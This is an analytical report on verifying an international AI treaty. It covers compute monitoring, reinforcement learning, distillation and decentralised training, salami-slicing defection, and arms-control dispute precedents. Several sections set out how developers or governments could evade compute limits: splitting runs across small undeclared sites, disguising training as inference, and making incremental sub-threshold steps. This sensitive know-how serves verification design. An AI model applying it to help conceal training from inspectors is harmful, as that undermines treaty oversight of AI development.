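Slow connections between groups of chips are a weaker barrier to training than they once seemed, because developers have become much better at compressing corrections. In the earlier example, one set of corrections for a 100-billion-parameter model took more than two days to send at one megabyte a second. Rahman assumes 150-fold compression with almost no loss, based on a published training run, which would cut the time to about 22 minutes. Kryś and colleagues add that newer methods can also let chips exchange corrections up to 500 times less often. Inspectors who relied on a speed limit would have to set it far lower than seemed necessary in 2024, which might interfere with ordinary use.

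Repeating declared jobs on trusted computers gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what training looks like from outside. Inspectors need to repeat only a random sample. If 1 per cent of the jobs in the operator's records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). If one job in a thousand were false, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The sample has to come from records the operator can't change afterwards. Results won't always match exactly, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. This check can't find work that the operator left out of the records, so inspectors would also use sensors and a count of unexplained chip-hours.

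### Why reinforcement learning is harder to classify

Much of a reinforcement learning run consists of inference, and the share is even larger by time than by computation. Suppose the developer trains on everything the model generates, and generation takes a third as much computation as training. Chips are often much less efficient at generating text than at training. If they were a tenth as efficient, generation would take up 77 per cent of the time. If the developer trained only on the best tenth of the attempts, generation would take up 97 per cent, and a program that classified chips by their average activity could well label the run as inference.

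A program that looked for individual updates should do better. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million answers in 198 hours. If the developers updated the model after every 512 answers, as they did in a smaller run, the updates came every 69 seconds on average. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for detecting updates, and Kimpson's success with training episodes of about five seconds, suggest that inspectors could detect updates even when they are far apart. The building's power meter would be less useful, because Kimpson and colleagues search for cycles that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, much shorter than the 69 seconds between updates.

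Nobody has shown that these methods work on reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their training runs doesn't mention it, and the two studies with current probes used ordinary full and light fine-tuning. A useful next experiment would record a real reinforcement learning run on a few dozen chips and test whether the classifiers can find it among chips serving customers.

No sensor will help if the developer generates the attempts at an "inference only" data centre and updates the model elsewhere. But the developer would have to keep sending the data centre new versions of the model, so inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters change. An operator that claims to run an existing model has no obvious reason to load a slightly different one every few hours.

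### What the owner of a teacher model can observe

Training the student model in distillation looks like ordinary fine-tuning. The same probe would detect both, but inspectors could not tell from power use or traffic within the cluster who wrote the training text. Most distillation runs are also too small for the developer to have to show inspectors the text itself.

The company that runs the teacher model can see much more. It knows which accounts sent which questions, when they sent them and who paid. It can see unusual use, such as one account requesting detailed solutions to thousands of unrelated exam questions, or many accounts with the same payment details sending similar questions.

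But honest customers can behave the same way. Companies that test AI models or write practice examinations also ask thousands of unrelated questions. Suppose a service has a million customers, 100 of whom are copying the model. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 90 copiers and about 10,000 honest customers. The provider can use these results to decide whom to investigate, but they would be poor evidence for accusing a foreign government of breaking a treaty.

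The records also belong to a company that may be competing with the one it accuses, so a treaty's technical body would want to examine them itself. They would contain customers' private conversations, but inspectors could limit the intrusion by first asking for account details, times and volumes, and requesting the text only where those looked suspicious.

These records don't exist when the teacher is an open model that the developer has downloaded. The developer can generate any amount of text on its own chips, and at a monitored site this would look like permitted inference. After a ban on large training runs, the strongest open models would be the easiest teachers to use without being detected.

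Scaffold building leaves even less evidence. The owner of a closed model can see retries, tool calls and unusual numbers of requests, but ordinary software produces these too, and a builder may divide the requests among several companies, as Land did. Inspectors will probably learn about a scaffold built around an open model on an undeclared cluster only if the builder publishes it or a colleague reports it.

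### Training spread across many small sites

A developer could also divide a large training run among sites that are each too small to need declaring. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates all the sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips and no single party is in charge. In a decentralised run, inspectors may have no one they can order to stop. Startups have already trained models with around 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

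The MIRI draft forbids such runs because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. Enforcing that ban is harder. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny being part of anything larger. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what such an operation would cost if it lasted up to two years and kept every site within the 16-chip limit on computing capacity.

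| Training computation | Sites | Cost of hardware | Computation needed for an equally good model at a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The run in the third row costs about 120 times as much as the one in the second, but yields a model only as good as one trained with about three times the computation. The method becomes inefficient because copies of the model at different sites drift apart and each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. Spreading a run across sites is therefore a poor way to build a frontier model, though it can cross the MIRI draft's ceiling cheaply.

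The simulator extrapolates a long way. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the Strict Threshold. The estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters. The figures for two sites need much less extrapolation than those for thousands. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training text, which may not hold for the largest runs.

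MIRI responded to these results by adding the memory limit to its definition of a cluster. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. But the limit doesn't affect the cheapest way to reach 10^24 FLOP, because 16 H100s have exactly the memory it allows.

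Rahman also rated six countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with checks on their location | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on undeclared clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
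| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Inspectors could check that a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted computer. The computer would send the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measure how long the reply takes. Since light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. If many chips stopped answering at once, inspectors would know something was wrong. Current chips lack this feature, and owners can't add it to chips without suitable built-in software, so covering most of the world's supply would take years.

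Monitoring internet traffic is a poor way to detect decentralised training because small sites can train together without exchanging unusual amounts of data. One early decentralised run exchanged corrections only once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues. Internet companies can't read encrypted data, and cloud companies would have to share information about their customers before anyone could tell that the sites were working together.

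Whistleblowers become more likely as an operation grows. MIRI imagines tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each, and argues that such an operation could hardly be kept secret. This is persuasive for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But Rahman estimates that a run at the draft's ceiling would use two sites, which a handful of people could look after. Each would look like a lawful university cluster, and the best clue that they were connected might be a record showing that the same buyer paid for both.

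## How an unclear line invites gradual defection

Inspectors may see exactly what a developer did and still be unable to say whether it broke the treaty. A rival government must then decide whether to make an accusation over a run that might have been lawful or a scaffold that the text may not cover. If it says nothing, the other side learns how far it can go. A government can abandon a treaty this way in steps, each too small or too ambiguous to provoke a response, a tactic known as salami-slicing. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off larger and larger slices of their own party.

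### Why small steps go unanswered

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated gradual defection with a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and each time he can argue that little has changed. Soon his parents are only asking him not to swim out of sight.

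Governments have the same trouble because nobody can define a commitment in every detail, and a minor violation does too little harm to justify enforcement. A violator can also stop a convoy or fly over a border and call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody objects, the act becomes a precedent and the next one can go further.

An invented model shows how much this favours small steps. Suppose a government responds to a suspected violation if

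*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is its confidence that a violation occurred, *L* is the harm, *C* is the cost of responding, and *F* is the extra cost if the charge turns out to be false. Let *p* be 0.6, *C* be 15 and *F* be 10, so that the right-hand side is 19. One large breach with a harm of 100 gives 60 on the left, and the government responds. If the violator divides the same breach into five slices of 20, each gives only 12, and the government lets all five pass.

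A government that added up the harm would respond to the second slice, because 0.6 × 40 is 24. But past harm is a reason to respond only if the response can reverse it, and nobody can untrain a model that people have already copied. The government would do better to look ahead, because if it expected all five slices, it would respond to the first. According to Maass, salami tactics appeal most to an expanding state when retaliation would do it serious harm, others are unlikely to reverse its gains, and it can calm fears about what it will do next.

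Ambiguity protects small violations much more than large ones. With these numbers, a government would need to be more than 83 per cent sure before responding to a single slice, but only 23 per cent sure for the whole breach. Better monitoring raises *p* only if the doubt is about what happened, not about what the treaty means. Inspectors could document a hundred reinforcement learning runs perfectly and still not know whether the generated attempts count as training under the treaty.

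### A plausible sequence for AI

Suppose a treaty limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP but exempts training that only makes a model safer. A national laboratory has a lawful open model and wants to turn it into an automated AI researcher.

| Step | What the laboratory does | Its defence if challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning | Trains the model in many runs, each just below the level that requires reporting | Each run was a separate experiment |
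| "Safety" training | Goes past the cap while teaching the model to find flaws in AI code | The exemption covers this work |
| Larger inference budget | Lets the model use 100 times more computation on each task | Inference is not training |
| New scaffold | Gives copies of the model shared notes, programming tools and a checker | This is ordinary software |

Each defence is at least arguable. The first would be good under the MIRI draft, which has no clause that adds successive runs together. The safety exemption is weaker, because a model that learns to find flaws in AI code also learns to write such code, but inspectors would still have to show how much of the gain was unrelated to safety.

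The model above assumes that every slice does the same harm, but the gains from these steps might multiply. If each step were worth a threefold increase in training computation, the four together would be worth an 81-fold increase. The scaffold, which is the step the treaty is least likely to cover, would raise the total from 27 to 81 if it were added last. That increase is about twice the gain from the other three steps together.

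A government that objected only at this point would have to explain why it had accepted everything before. In Schelling's absurd example, if the United States let the Soviet Union take California and then went to war over Texas, the Soviets could complain that the Americans had misled them. The laboratory might not have planned to evade the treaty. Engineers normally improve their systems a little at a time, and from outside this would look the same as deliberate evasion in small steps.

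### RAND's model of mutual restraint

Whether a state gains from cheating also depends on how long it will suffer the consequences. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon studied this in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of two rival states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most mental work. At the start, each state chooses how much oversight of its own AI industry to add beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret, and neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

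In the model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating by states that expect to suffer from any disaster they cause. But it does not deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first, so whether that state holds back depends on how likely it is to be caught. An unclear rule weakens detection even when inspectors see everything, because a rival that can't tell whether what it has seen is prohibited has no agreed violation to punish.

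A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying, so it needs domestic oversight. Even when both sides want restraint, it can fail if one doubts that the other will reveal what its industry is doing. The state that finds transparency more burdensome limits how much restraint is possible, so RAND suggests helping a rival pay for its oversight, as well as building chip registries, licensing and audits at home. Good domestic records would also make it harder for a government to claim that a laboratory had acted without its knowledge.

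Verification deters cheating less as states come to believe that AGI is near, because less time remains for punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret step gives a state a benefit of 10, its rival detects half of all such steps, and a detected cheater suffers a penalty of 2 a month until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each month, the average wait is 50 months and the expected penalty is 50. If the monthly chance rises to 25 per cent, the average wait is four months and the expected penalty falls to 4, so the state gains by cheating. Even if the rival detected every step, the expected penalty would be only 8, still less than the benefit of 10.

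RAND therefore recommends agreeing early on measures that tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand. For example, a treaty might deny violators a share of AGI's benefits. This would work only if the violator still needed something from the others once it had AGI, which is doubtful if AGI gives it a decisive advantage. The model also can't predict when deterrence would fail in practice, because that depends on how much each government thinks a lead is worth.

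### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades over a similar boundary in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, so that neither country would need ever more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. It did not limit defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles, so a country could have built an air defence system that also stopped long-range missiles. To prevent this, Article VI prohibited giving other systems that capability or testing them "in an ABM mode".

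The ABM Treaty didn't define testing "in an ABM mode", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The United States issued its own definition in 1972, based on factors such as the target's flight path and the height of the test. It also used a rule of thumb called the Foster Box, under which a test needed closer review if the target travelled faster than 2 kilometres a second or the interception happened above 40 kilometres. The two countries agreed on a definition in 1978 but kept it secret. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the United States repeatedly questioned Soviet compliance during the treaty's first fifteen years. Most of the complaints concerned grey areas, and the two sides settled them by working out agreed statements.

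New weapons then reopened the question. Iraq's missile attacks during the 1991 Gulf War increased American interest in "theatre" defences against short- and medium-range missiles. But the agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. If that range was the boundary, the treaty would restrict any defence designed to stop China's newer 3,500-kilometre missile.

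Talks began in 1993, and the United States proposed that the treaty cover only systems shown in a test to be able to destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. Long-range missiles reach at least 7 kilometres a second. Russia wanted a threshold of 3 kilometres a second for targets and a limit on interceptor speed as well. It refused to rely on test results, because a system might be able to stop Russian missiles without having done so in a trial. The United States rejected a general limit on interceptor speed, which would have ruled out the 4 to 4.8 kilometre-a-second naval interceptors it was considering.

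The parties to an AI treaty could easily disagree in the same way. One would count only the test scores a model had achieved, while the other would count what it might achieve with better fine-tuning or a new scaffold.

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin reached a compromise in March 1997, and the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet states signed the agreements that September. An interceptor no faster than 3 kilometres a second would comply automatically if its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors were subject to the same target limits, but each country would still judge its own systems against the 1978 definition, which the agreements left unchanged (text published by the Federation of American Scientists, 1997). The parties banned space-based interceptors because nobody could tell which missiles they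 were meant to stop. They also agreed to exchange information about tests and plans every year.

Some supporters of arms control criticised the result because an interceptor's performance falls off gradually as targets get faster, so one able to hit a target at 5 kilometres a second could still be of some use at 7. Members of Congress criticised it too, fearing that the United States would "dumb down" its systems to avoid arguments and that Russia would use consultations to obstruct American plans. The United States left the treaty in 2002, before the agreements had taken effect.

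The Americans negotiated openly, so this is poor evidence about secret, gradual defection. It is better evidence about how hard vague terms are to apply when technology changes. The parties had used the term "tested in an ABM mode" for about twenty years, but needed nearly four more to agree on how it applied to one new class of weapon. AI developers can produce a new training method or scaffold in months.

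### Cruisers that weighed too much

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 drew a much clearer line. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, according to the terms quoted in *Treaty Cruiser*. The treaty's definitions, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, classed any heavier new warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship, the category that included battleships. Exceeding the limit even slightly should therefore have had serious legal consequences.

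The 10,000-ton limit applied to "standard displacement", which left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. Italy's cruiser *Gorizia*, completed in 1931, displaced 14,330 tons fully loaded. Its standard displacement was 11,712 tons, 17 per cent over the limit, but a foreign officer watching it pass could hardly tell how much of the weight was fuel. Italy continued to present it as a 10,000-ton ship.

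In August 1936 an explosion in an aviation fuel tank forced the *Gorizia* to put in at Gibraltar, a British base, for repairs. British officials examined the ship in dry dock and concluded that it was over the limit, but Britain made no formal complaint.

In the model's terms, *p* was close to 1, but *L* was only 1,700 tons on one ship. The treaty was also due to expire four months later, which left little time for any penalty to matter. A clear number and physical evidence were not enough to produce a response. A fair count would have included all four ships of the class, which together exceeded the limit by at least 5,300 tons, more than half of another cruiser.

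Governments had already seen the need to limit total tonnage. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the combined tonnage of each country's cruisers, destroyers and submarines at the end of 1936, as another copy at the National Library of New Zealand shows. Those limits bound only the United States, Britain and Japan, not Italy. Any error in a ship's declared tonnage would also carry into the total. If Italy had been bound by a total and had declared each ship at 10,000 tons, the total would have left out the extra 5,300 tons.

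### Adding up the steps

A cumulative limit is the most direct response to salami-slicing, because it makes a government compare the whole sequence of steps with the threshold. The running total described earlier would do this for training runs, but it would require registering every new version of a model. It would not count the scaffold, the last step in the laboratory's sequence, because a scaffold uses hardly any computation of its own.

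For scaffolds and inference, testers could compare each system with the model as it stood when the treaty began, instead of with last year's version. If the allowance were 15 per cent, a system that improved by 10 per cent a year would pass every annual comparison but fail a comparison with the original in the second year. This rule would mostly burden honest developers, who might reach the limit through several years of ordinary maintenance and then have to stop.

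### Clauses against circumvention

Drafters can also add a general-purpose clause that prohibits a result or purpose, whatever the method. Article VI of the ABM Treaty did this for missile defences. The London treaty had a narrower clause that prohibited designing and building an aircraft carrier to carry heavier guns than the treaty authorised, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Such a ship would therefore have violated the treaty even before the navy installed the guns.

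An AI treaty could bar parties from using a series of training runs, extra inference or software to obtain a system that they could not lawfully train in one run. This would cover all four of the laboratory's steps, including any that used methods invented after the treaty was written. But inspectors would have to show what the finished system could do and how that compared with what a single lawful run could produce, so *p* would often be low. A hostile government could also use the clause to accuse a rival over almost any improvement. The clause would be more useful as a backstop to numerical limits than as the main rule.

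### Safe harbours

The 1997 agreement on slower interceptors gave developers a safe harbour, a set of conditions that, if met, guaranteed compliance. According to a fact sheet at the Federation of American Scientists, the only conditions were on the test targets. Safe harbours spare honest developers from arguing over every case and let inspectors concentrate on the rest. They also make it easier for a government to accuse someone who has ignored a clear way to comply.

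Developers will design their work to fit just inside any safe harbour. If the treaty exempted fine-tuning runs below 10^20 FLOP, someone could repeat the *s1* distillation run, which used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, eight times within the allowance. A workable safe harbour would have to apply to cumulative compute and exclude models that had scored close to the prohibited line. It should also expire after a year or two, because better methods would let developers achieve more with the same compute.

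### Asking before acting

A treaty could require a government to ask about doubtful work before starting it. The ABM Treaty similarly required its parties to discuss defences based on new physical principles in a joint commission, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. Such a requirement removes much of the benefit of ambiguity, because a government that went ahead without asking could no longer claim an honest mistake.

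Someone has to decide whether disputed work may continue while the parties discuss it. In 1995 the United States proposed that each side could test faster interceptors, subject to its own legal review, until the two reached a formal agreement. Russia refused. The developer gains by delaying talks if work may continue, while its rival gains from delay if work must stop. An AI treaty could set a deadline of, say, 60 days and forbid the work until then, though even that is a long pause in such a fast-changing field.

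Asking about a project also reveals what a laboratory is planning. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that the problems of verification make one another worse. Additional assurance can expose valuable secrets, while protecting them leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. Governments could reveal less by asking about a general type of method instead of a particular project, but the answer might not settle the case they cared about.

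### Making small responses cheap

A government that can respond only with drastic action will tolerate a great deal before it acts. If *C* is 50 in the model, the right-hand side rises to 54, so even a government that adds up the harm won't respond until the fifth slice, when the violator has finished. Threats to sabotage a rival's data centres have this weakness. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

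If *C* is only 5, the right-hand side falls to 9, and each slice of 20 draws a response. A government might first request records, then ask for an extra inspection, and then delay a shipment of chips. Schelling gives the example of French forces that refused to leave part of northern Italy in 1945. President Truman stopped supplying the French army, which depended on American goods, and the French withdrew. A chip-exporting country has similar power over a buyer, but only until the buyer has enough chips or can make its own.

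Small penalties may not deter a violator. If a slice is worth 20 to the violator and the penalty is 5, it will keep going, so penalties have to rise with each repeated violation. And if a government makes accusations when it is only 60 per cent sure, two in five will be false. After many such accusations, others may stop taking that government's claims seriously.

Schelling also suggests that a state that can't enforce every detail might benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. Such a reputation would be dangerous between nuclear powers, but random audits offer a milder form of the same uncertainty. If each doubtful step had a one-in-four chance of a full examination, inspectors would examine at least one step in 76 per cent of five-step sequences. However, honest laboratories would also have to open their code and data at unpredictable times. An audit can establish what a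 laboratory did, but if the rule is unclear, the two governments still need a way to agree on what it means.

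## How disputes over alleged violations could be settled

Governments have argued over technical charges under arms control treaties for half a century. Some arguments ended with an admission or a shared method of measurement, while others helped end the treaty. An AI treaty would produce similar charges, such as a claim that a data centre trained a model when it was supposed to be answering customers' questions. In the older cases, the outcome depended largely on who could bring a charge, what evidence they shared and who decided.

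### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty's vague testing clause caused the dispute described in the previous section. The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private and either government could raise a complaint. Neither had to share its intelligence with the other, and the commission could settle a complaint only if both agreed.

The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Soviet territory. The United States complained to the commission that autumn. The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track objects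 in space, which the treaty permitted, and complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

The photographs showed where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the two sides argued about its purpose. In September 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen tour the unfinished building, and the next month it suspended construction. In 1989 it agreed to demolish the radar, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a new agreement to cut long-range missiles, and the United States had said it would not conclude one until the radar was gone.

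### Measuring 150 kilotons

The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was about measurement itself. To check the treaty's 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, outsiders had to estimate each test's size mainly from its seismic magnitude, which describes how strongly the ground shook at distant stations. Seismologists converted magnitude to explosive yield with a formula of this kind:

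Magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of *b* is about 0.75, but *a* depends on the rock beneath the test site. The rock under Nevada, where the United States had worked out its formula, absorbs more of the signal than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion produced a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. If the difference in magnitude were 0.3 and an analyst ignored it, the estimated yield would be about 2.5 times too high (10^(0.3/0.75)), and a lawful 150-kiloton test would be estimated at 377 kilotons.

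In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the tests were consistent with it. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to exchange the exact yields of some past tests after ratifying the treaty, so that each could correct its formula for estimating yields. The United States delayed ratification partly because it doubted Soviet compliance, so it did not receive the data that might have removed that doubt.

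The two governments ended this circular dispute by measuring explosions together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each invited the other's scientists to its test site. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the Soviet explosion and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, which gives the yield without a seismic formula. Soviet scientists made their own measurements in Nevada. A protocol signed in 1990 gave each country the right to use this method on the other's larger tests, and the treaty finally took effect that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so nobody used the new procedure to settle a charge against it.

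The treaty's drafters also reached an understanding in 1974 that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI treaty might need a similar allowance, since even an honest developer's estimate of its training computation can be wrong by tens of per cent.

### The missile that nobody measured

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Either side could take a complaint to a Special Verification Commission, which also worked by agreement. Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that inspections ended in 2001, after thirteen years. When the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, the treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspect.

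At first the United States did not publicly name the missile. It gave Russia some details privately but held others back to protect its sources, and Russia complained that the charge was too vague to answer. After American officials identified the missile as the 9M729 in 2017, Russia confirmed that it existed but said that its range was under 500 kilometres.

US officials based their case on a combination of tests. They said Russia had first flown the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which could be lawful for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft, and then a shorter distance from a mobile launcher on the ground. Each flight had an innocent explanation, but together they suggested a forbidden weapon. A laboratory that split up its training runs could likewise offer an innocent explanation for each one.

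The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers, but the United States stayed away because nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at it. The two governments had not agreed on any test for measuring it. Neither was strongly committed to the treaty by then, partly because it left China free to build the same missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

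### An inspection that nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives an accuser much stronger procedures. Any member can ask another to explain a doubtful situation, and the other must answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 countries used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, but its reply consisted largely of questions and did not explain the poisoning.

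A member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or at least 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. The accuser and the accused don't vote. The accused government can still protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment unrelated to the charge, but it must then try to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

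In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and could expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return. If the inspectors arrived too late to find evidence, their report would also clear a guilty government. But members have acted on other evidence. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons.

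### Iran and the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own inspectors, and its 35-country Board of Governors can find a state in breach by majority vote. The IAEA's case against Iran began with traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. In November 2024 the Board asked Iran for "technically credible explanations" of the traces, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate fully since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

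Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, according to the Persian text of an agency report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections.

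That agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November the Board demanded access and precise information about Iran's enriched uranium, with 19 members in favour, Associated Press (2025) reported. Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). A new war with Israel and the United States began in February 2026. The Board repeated its demand in June but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026). In September the Board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years.

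On 13 November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material in Iran (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This is not a finding that Iran had diverted any. Before the first attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Inspectors have not regained access to the attacked sites, so they can't say where that uranium is.

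Iran says that the Board exceeded its legal authority, that normal inspections can't resume in abnormal conditions, and that one of the Board's members is a country that attacked Iran, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects normal IAEA inspections under abnormal conditions*. A deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Russia and China support Iran's position, and the three countries asked for credible assurances against further attacks in a joint statement carried by Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*.

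Referral to the Security Council has not ended the deadlock. When IAEA head Rafael Grossi addressed the Council in October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They lost by 11 votes to 2, but either could veto a resolution imposing penalties.

### What the settled cases had in common

| Case | Who could bring a charge | Evidence shared | Who decided | Outcome |
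|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Either government | Little at first, then a visit to the site | Both governments together | Soviet admission and demolition |
| Soviet test yields | Either government | Joint measurements at both test sites | Both governments together | Agreed method of measurement |
| 9M729 missile | Either government | Some test details, then a display | Nobody, for lack of agreement | United States left the treaty |
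| Chemical weapons | Any member | Written answers, inspectors' reports | Council or all members, by vote | No challenge inspection in 25 years |
| Iran's uranium | Inspectors or Board members | Samples, declarations and foreign intelligence | Board, by majority | Referred to the Security Council, unresolved |

The disputes over Soviet test yields and the radar ended after the accused government allowed outsiders in. The evidence about the radar was visible and the rule was fairly clear, but settling the dispute over the tests also required a measurement that both sides accepted. The IAEA has such a measurement, since inspectors can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, but it lacks access. In the missile dispute, the parties had neither access nor an agreed measurement.

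A wish to keep the treaty may have mattered more than either. The Soviet Union opened its radar and its test site only after Gorbachev had changed its foreign policy, and Russia and the United States made no comparable effort to save the INF Treaty. But goodwill alone would not have settled the argument over yields, because without a common measurement the Soviet Union could have kept every test below 150 kilotons and still seemed to be breaking the limit. Negotiators can't guarantee goodwill in an AI treaty, but they can agree on measurements and access before anyone makes an accusation.

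### Who can order an inspection under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft takes much of its procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the draft's Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Convention allows. An accuser who isn't satisfied can go to the draft's Executive Council, which may ask the technical body to collect documents and hold closed sessions.

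The accuser can also request a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the Council calls for one, the host government has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from another party may search people and vehicles that leave.

The voting rule is nearly the opposite of the Convention's. Article III requires consensus for all the Council's active decisions, and Article X repeats the requirement for challenge inspections. At first the Council has only two members, the United States and China, so either can block an inspection of its own territory.

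A country outside the Council has no such veto, and the Council could order an inspection over its objection. But Article X requires the accused party to approve the inspectors, so it might reject one name after another. The technical body is supposed to help the parties maintain lists of approved inspectors. These lists would prevent repeated rejections if a party couldn't remove names after being accused, but the draft doesn't forbid that.

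The same consensus rule applies to rulings on violations, so the Council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's vote. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to switch off that country's chips.

Copying the Convention's rule would change this, because if the United States accused China, neither could vote, and a Council of two would have nobody left to stop the inspection. Each country could in effect inspect the other whenever it chose, up to the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

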